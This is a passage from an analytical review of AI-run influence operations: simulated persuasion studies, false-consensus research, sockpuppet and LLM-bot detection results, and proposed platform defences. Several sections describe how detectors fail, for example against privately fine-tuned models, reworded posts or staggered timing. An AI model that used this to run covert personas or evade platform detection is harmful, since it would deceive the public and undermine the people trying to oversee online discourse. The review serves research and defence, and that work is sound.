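*IO Factory*, which Olejnik and others published in August 2026, goes further and simulates the audience as well. In its main experiments, 10,000 simulated citizens use a social network together with 1,000 AI operators. A language model decides what each citizen does. Each citizen also has a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude such as trust in public institutions. When a citizen sees a relevant post, a model rates it, and a fixed rule changes the score:

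change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the citizen's weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence

If persuasiveness is 0.6, trust 0.5, confidence 0.9, the update rate 0.1 and all other factors 1, the citizen's score rises by 0.027. The repetition weight shrinks when the citizen sees the same post again.

The researchers ran every simulation twice, with and without the operators, and subtracted the change without them from the change with them. If trust falls by 0.5 points with the operators and by 0.2 without them, the operators lowered it by 0.3. Over 13 such pairs, the operators raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132. In a separate experiment, they lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336.

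These numbers are weak evidence about real people, because the researchers built the persuasion into the simulator. A post that the judge considers relevant and persuasive automatically moves a trusting citizen, whereas a real reader may scroll past it or forget it. The size of the effect depends on an update rate that the researchers chose. All three effects were statistically significant, but this only means that the simulator produces them reliably. The simulation also had unusually many operators, one for every ten citizens, and about half of the citizens came into contact with them.

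The simulator's designers say it does not estimate real-world persuasion. They present it as a way to make assumptions explicit and practise defence. The results also can't show that AI operators do better than human ones, because the comparison runs contain no operators.

### The dispute over false consensus

The studies so far mostly test whether a message changes the mind of the person who reads it. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that personas can also influence people by making an opinion look widespread. Suppose thirty apparent residents, instead of three, complain about the plan to close the shopping street to cars. They write in different styles, belong to different parties and post in different groups. A reader may find all their arguments poor and still conclude that the town is against the plan. Schroeder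 and colleagues expect people to adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to the evidence. Agreement among thirty people is informative only if they made up their minds independently, so agreement among thirty personas run by one operator is not informative.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that older operations may be a poor guide to those run by AI agents. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large human-operated campaign on Twitter. They cite research that found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of the content. They attribute some of this to the cost and slow pace of human work, which AI agents could avoid. They call the harms they describe "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms and audiences respond. Schroeder, Cha and Kunst, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on *IO Factory*, but the simulator does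 little to support this part of the argument because its update rule has no factor for how many different accounts seem to agree.

In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT reword repeated posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about the COVID-19 pandemic. They then showed 1,200 participants the original repeated posts, the reworded ones or unrelated control posts. Compared with the control group, people who saw the reworded posts thought that more people believed the campaign's false story. They were not significantly more likely to believe it themselves, although an exploratory analysis found a larger increase in belief among Republicans than among Democrats.

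Only the reworded posts had a significant effect on perceived consensus compared with the control posts, but the difference between reworded and identical posts was not significant, so rewording did not clearly work better than copying. The experiment supports the claim that repeated messages can make an opinion look popular. It provides much less support for the claim that people then adopt the opinion because it looks popular. The stories were famous and most participants already rejected them, so a less familiar subject might have produced a larger effect.

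DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of influence campaigns, but leaves open their effect on public opinion. The DCWeekly study supports her on quantity, and the changes Two Six found on X are consistent with a gain in quality. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasion found in studies does not carry over to the real world. Kalla's experiment is good evidence for that view in conversations between one chatbot and one user. The lack of known successful campaigns is weaker evidence, because a campaign that changed people's views by faking a consensus would look like an ordinary change in public opinion.

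An operation can also influence politics by changing what people talk about, even if it doesn't change their beliefs. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who co-wrote the DCWeekly study, told Jackson and Hendrix how they tried to measure this. They tracked 11 false stories about Zelenskyy's supposed luxury purchases by counting posts on X that contained both his name and a telltale word such as "yacht" or "Cartier". On average, a story made up about 8% of the conversation about him in the week after it appeared. The count can include posts that mock or debunk the story, but it is evidence that planted stories can change what people discuss. It doesn't show that AI personas could do the same, because the operators relied largely on human influencers to spread the stories.

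To test the false-consensus argument directly, researchers could place groups of personas in some communities and not in others, then compare opinions months later. Doing this secretly in real communities would repeat the Zurich experiment's ethical problem on a larger scale. Volunteers could join a purpose-built forum instead, though people who know they are in a study may be more suspicious of other members.

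## Account data: how sockpuppets are detected

To build a sockpuppet detector, researchers first need accounts that they know share an owner. They usually have to infer this from data that only the platform holds. Disqus, which runs comment sections for other websites, gave Kumar and colleagues such data for *An Army of Me*. It covered 62.7 million posts by 2.9 million users in nine communities, including CNN, Breitbart and the music site allkpop.

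### Sockpuppets in comment sections

Kumar and colleagues labelled the sockpuppets in four steps:

1. In each community, they discarded the 5% of IP addresses with the most users, because strangers can share an address through an office network or a national proxy. They also discarded the 5% of accounts that had used the most addresses.
2. They looked for two accounts that had posted from the same IP address, in the same discussion and within 15 minutes of each other. A discussion is all the comments under one article.
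3. If this had happened in at least three discussions, they labelled both accounts as sockpuppets.
4. They merged overlapping pairs. If A matched B and B matched C, all three went into one group.

The researchers chose a threshold of three discussions because paired accounts were most alike in posting time and post length at that level. The rule produced 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, most of them pairs. Nobody confirmed the labels with the account owners, and a couple who comment on the same articles from a shared home connection could be mislabeled as sockpuppets. The rule also misses anyone who uses a different connection for each account.

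The sockpuppets wrote 699 posts on average and ordinary users 19, so the researchers compared each sockpuppet's writing with an ordinary user's who had posted about as often in the same discussions. Two sockpuppets run by the same person wrote more like each other than like the ordinary user, which suggests that few puppetmasters kept one polite account and one abusive one. On average, these pairs met in 6.57 comment threads and voted on each other's posts 9.35 times, compared with 0.33 threads and 0.40 votes for random pairs of ordinary users. Nearly all of the sockpuppets' votes on each other's posts were positive.

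Accounts counted as "pretenders" if it took five or more single-character changes to turn one display name into the other. The accounts in 947 groups met this test, and those in 403 did not. The test is a crude measure of deceit, since someone can openly use two very different names.

To find out whether sockpuppets supported each other, the researchers counted words of agreement and disagreement in their replies. About 30% supported their partner, 10% opposed it and 60% did neither. Some of the opponents made arguments that were easy to refute, perhaps to discredit the other side. Among supporters, 74% were pretenders, compared with 58% of opponents, as one would expect if the aim was to fake a consensus. But word counts miss sarcasm and agreement expressed in other words, so the 60% probably includes some supporters.

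### What a good score means

Kumar and colleagues then trained classifiers on these labels and evaluated them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random true case above a random false one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Evidence used | Is this account a sockpuppet? | Do these two accounts share an owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, such as posting times and replies | 0.59 | 0.86 |
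| Community reaction, such as votes and deletions | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Text | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| All three | 0.68 | 0.91 |

Finding a known sockpuppet's partner is thus much easier than recognising a sockpuppet on its own. But the score of 0.91 partly reflects the labelling rule, which selected accounts that comment under the same articles at nearly the same time. The classifier used similar information, including how many threads two accounts shared. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing ordinary accounts from the same discussions for comparison, but did not remove it. The text score of 0.80 is less affected, though the researchers had set the threshold of three discussions partly because post lengths matched best at that level. None of the scores applies to operators who keep their accounts apart, because the rule never labelled those accounts.

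The tests also contained equal numbers of true and false cases, whereas real sockpuppets are rare. On CNN, the rule labelled 1,191 of 846,436 users as sockpuppets. A detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary users would flag about 950 sockpuppets and 42,000 innocent people, so only about 2% of its flags would be right. Even if CNN had ten times as many sockpuppets, fewer than one flag in five would be right. Checking every pair of users would be worse still, since CNN had about 358 billion possible pairs, so pair detection is practical only when an investigator already has a suspect.

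### Wikipedia's investigations

On Wikipedia, an investigation usually begins when editors accuse an account of being a sockpuppet. An administrator then weighs the evidence, sometimes with the help of technical logs. Raszewski and De Kock collected 23,610 of these investigations and tried to recognise each puppetmaster from the short notes editors write to summarise their changes.

One investigation rarely contains enough text to train a model. A model trained on all of them at once learns how sockpuppets write in general, which is little help in recognising a particular person. Raszewski and De Kock therefore used meta-learning, which trains a model to learn quickly from a few examples. For each of 12,194 investigations, a copy of the general model took five learning steps on that case. The general model then moved a fifth of the way towards the copy:

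new general model = old general model + 0.2 × (adapted copy − old general model)

Raszewski and De Kock tested the result on 1,355 other investigations. In each one, the model learned from the group's most active account and was then used to distinguish edits by the remaining sockpuppets from other people's edits to the same articles. It reached an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the same design without meta-learning. Precision, the share of flagged edits that came from sockpuppets, rose from 60% to 69%. About three in ten flags were still wrong, even though sockpuppets had made about a third of the edits in the data. They conclude that the method can't replace human investigators but could give them extra evidence. They did not test it on notes written by an LLM.

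### Text written by language models

Matching accounts by style works because people carry their writing habits from one account to the next. Those habits may disappear if an LLM writes for every account. The clumsy, repetitive language of older bots came from templates and weak software, as *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) explains, so it goes away once operators have a better text generator. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang and Lin, 2026) cites research in which leading bot detectors did notably worse on accounts run by LLMs.

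Researchers have therefore started to look for traces of the AI itself. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) used two open-weight models to imitate thousands of real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. They trained detectors on the real and imitated messages, then tested them on real Twitter bots whose posts had revealed them as bots. On single messages, the best AUC fell from 0.97 on their own data to 0.72 on the Twitter bots. Averaging the scores of all of an account's messages raised the best AUC on the Twitter bots to 0.99, and 20 messages were enough for about 0.97.

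Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that these bots were easy to detect. They date from 2023, when generated text was worse than it is now, and the researchers who collected them could find only bots that had exposed themselves. The test therefore shows that the detectors work on older bots, but operators will move to newer models. Within the study, the larger model's text was harder to detect. The best detector's AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.96, but the AUC of Binoculars, an existing detector, fell from 0.73 to 0.61.

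Operators can also adapt a model privately. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) trained several models further on ordinary tweets to make them sound like Twitter users. The table shows how often people and detectors correctly judged whether a single post was AI-written. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Standard GPT-4o | Privately adapted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
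| Detector trained on that model's own posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

A defender would rarely have posts known to come from an operator's private model. A detector trained on standard GPT-4o's posts scored 50.5% on the adapted version's posts, no better than chance. Trokhymovych and colleagues expect few operators to adapt models to imitate people, because of the resources it takes. But Dawkins and colleagues spent at most $26 on any of their models, although copying the general tone of Twitter is easier than copying a particular person. Averaging over many posts should help when single posts contain some signal, as they did for the detector trained on the right model, but it can't help one that performs at chance.

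Using AI can also leave a new trace. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, trained a model to judge whether two conversations came from the same LLM with the same hidden instructions. It reached an AUC of 0.77 with one conversation from each agent and 0.94 with 50 from each. On real chats with suspected scammers, it scored 0.81 after the researchers removed repeated messages. The method is suited to detecting a scammer who uses one script everywhere, but forty personas with forty sets of instructions would count as forty different agents, even if one person ran them all.

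Detectors can also score highly because the bots in a test are easy to tell from the real users. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that many benchmarks compare bots with randomly chosen users, most of whom post far less. It recommends comparing bots with equally active real people, and testing detectors on later data and other platforms.

### Faces, timing, networks and infrastructure

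The generative adversarial networks (GANs) behind early AI-generated profile pictures placed the eyes in almost the same position every time. *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (2024) used this cue and human checks to estimate that at least 0.021% to 0.044% of active Twitter users had such a picture, or around 10,000 daily active accounts. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) searched about 15 million profile pictures with a different detector and found 7,723 accounts with GAN faces, or 0.052%. Both methods target GAN faces, and other types of generator may place the eyes elsewhere. A synthetic face also doesn't prove that an account is a sockpuppet, since some people use one to avoid showing their own.

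Timing and repetition still expose careless operators. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) classed 66% of 174,458 AI agents on one platform as "puppets", and a manual check of 200 of these found 94% were correctly flagged. Most of the flagged agents had posted several times within a second or two, or had repeated themselves. Only 27 accounts were flagged for posting in the same thread within five seconds as part of a large group, so the 66% is better evidence of automation than of shared control.

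Campaigns that hide their coordination are much harder to detect. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) planted campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels among real Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. An LLM wrote the invented channels' posts, which were mostly filler about the day's news with a fictional story mixed in. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its posts, dropped the links or spread the posts out over time. Simultaneous posting is also weak evidence of coordination on Telegram, because ordinary channels made a tenth of their forwards within about two minutes of the original post.

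Comparing the meaning of posts worked better. It exposed campaigns that pushed their story loudly, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, but it missed quiet ones. It also wrongly flagged real channels, more often for some political perspectives than for others.

An account's position in a network is harder to fake than its posts because it depends on other people. An LLM can write a friendly reply, but it can't make an established forum member answer. Network position becomes a less reliable signal if personas patiently build relationships with real users, as those in Anthropic's 2025 case tried to do.

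Shared infrastructure is the signal that AI writing affects least. Better prose doesn't change which server hosts a website. Shared hosting linked the French agency's fake newsrooms even though they had different names and politics. Operators can hide such links, but one mistake may connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated.

AI agents may also be traceable through the company that runs the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes placing a distinctive marker where a suspicious agent will read it, so that the company can find the marker in its records and identify the account behind the agent. This can't work if the operator runs an open-weight model on private hardware.

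### Proposed defences

Schroeder and colleagues want to make influence operations more expensive and more likely to be discovered, though they do not expect any defence to stop every one. They first propose that platforms search continuously for coordination that would be statistically unlikely among independent people, which does not require anyone to judge which posts are true. Platforms would also submit these detectors to public audits.

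Real activists also coordinate. If a shopkeepers' group asks its members to comment before a council vote, forty real people may make the same argument within an hour. People can also post similar messages at the same time without an organiser, for example after shocking news. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect operators to imitate genuine grassroots campaigns. Malkamäki and colleagues recommend combining evidence about content, accounts and coordination, and checking whether participants disclosed what they were doing. Combining evidence is sounder than acting on one score, especially if a detector's mistakes fall mainly on one political side. Trokhymovych and colleagues oppose automatic bans and want a person to review any punishment.

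Schroeder and colleagues also suggest testing detectors on simulated networks, but the results from *TeleTwin* are discouraging. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted campaigns in a simulation of Telegram, and every detector failed there. The simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so a campaign did not stand out. A detector's failure in such a simulation is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a real platform.

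The second proposal is privacy-preserving verification, which would let people prove they are real and still post anonymously. It would make fake personas harder to create, but many people have no identity documents, and biometric checks create privacy risks. Criminals can also hijack verified accounts, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest repeating the checks. A badly designed system could expose dissidents and whistleblowers.

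Third, they propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would pool evidence and publish verified reports. This could help with a basic weakness of the case reports, since developers see the prompts while platforms see the accounts. But platforms may be reluctant to take part, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Governments could force them to join, but might then use the rules against platforms they dislike.

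Cyborg propaganda, in which real supporters post what an organiser's AI system has written in their style, gets around most of these defences. The accounts, faces, friends and internet connections all belong to real people, who would pass any identity check. Detecting AI text would not be enough to identify it either, because someone writing in a second language may use the same tools to express their own opinion. Kunst and colleagues cite reporting that LogiVote, a cyborg propaganda product, has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

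Kunst and colleagues take the argument for such systems seriously. Supporters may be pooling their voices much as workers do in a union, and AI can help people who struggle to put their views into words. They argue that this defence holds only if poorly funded groups have equal access to the tools, participants can see who is behind a message and change it substantially, and the organiser is publicly accountable. They judge that commercial systems meet none of these conditions, although some of their evidence is marketing material, which shows what a company advertises rather than what its customers do.

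They therefore want to regulate the organisers, partly by treating them as political action committees, which must disclose their finances in the United States. Companies that sell such apps openly are easier to regulate than a covert network, because someone running accounts for thirty invented residents would not register.
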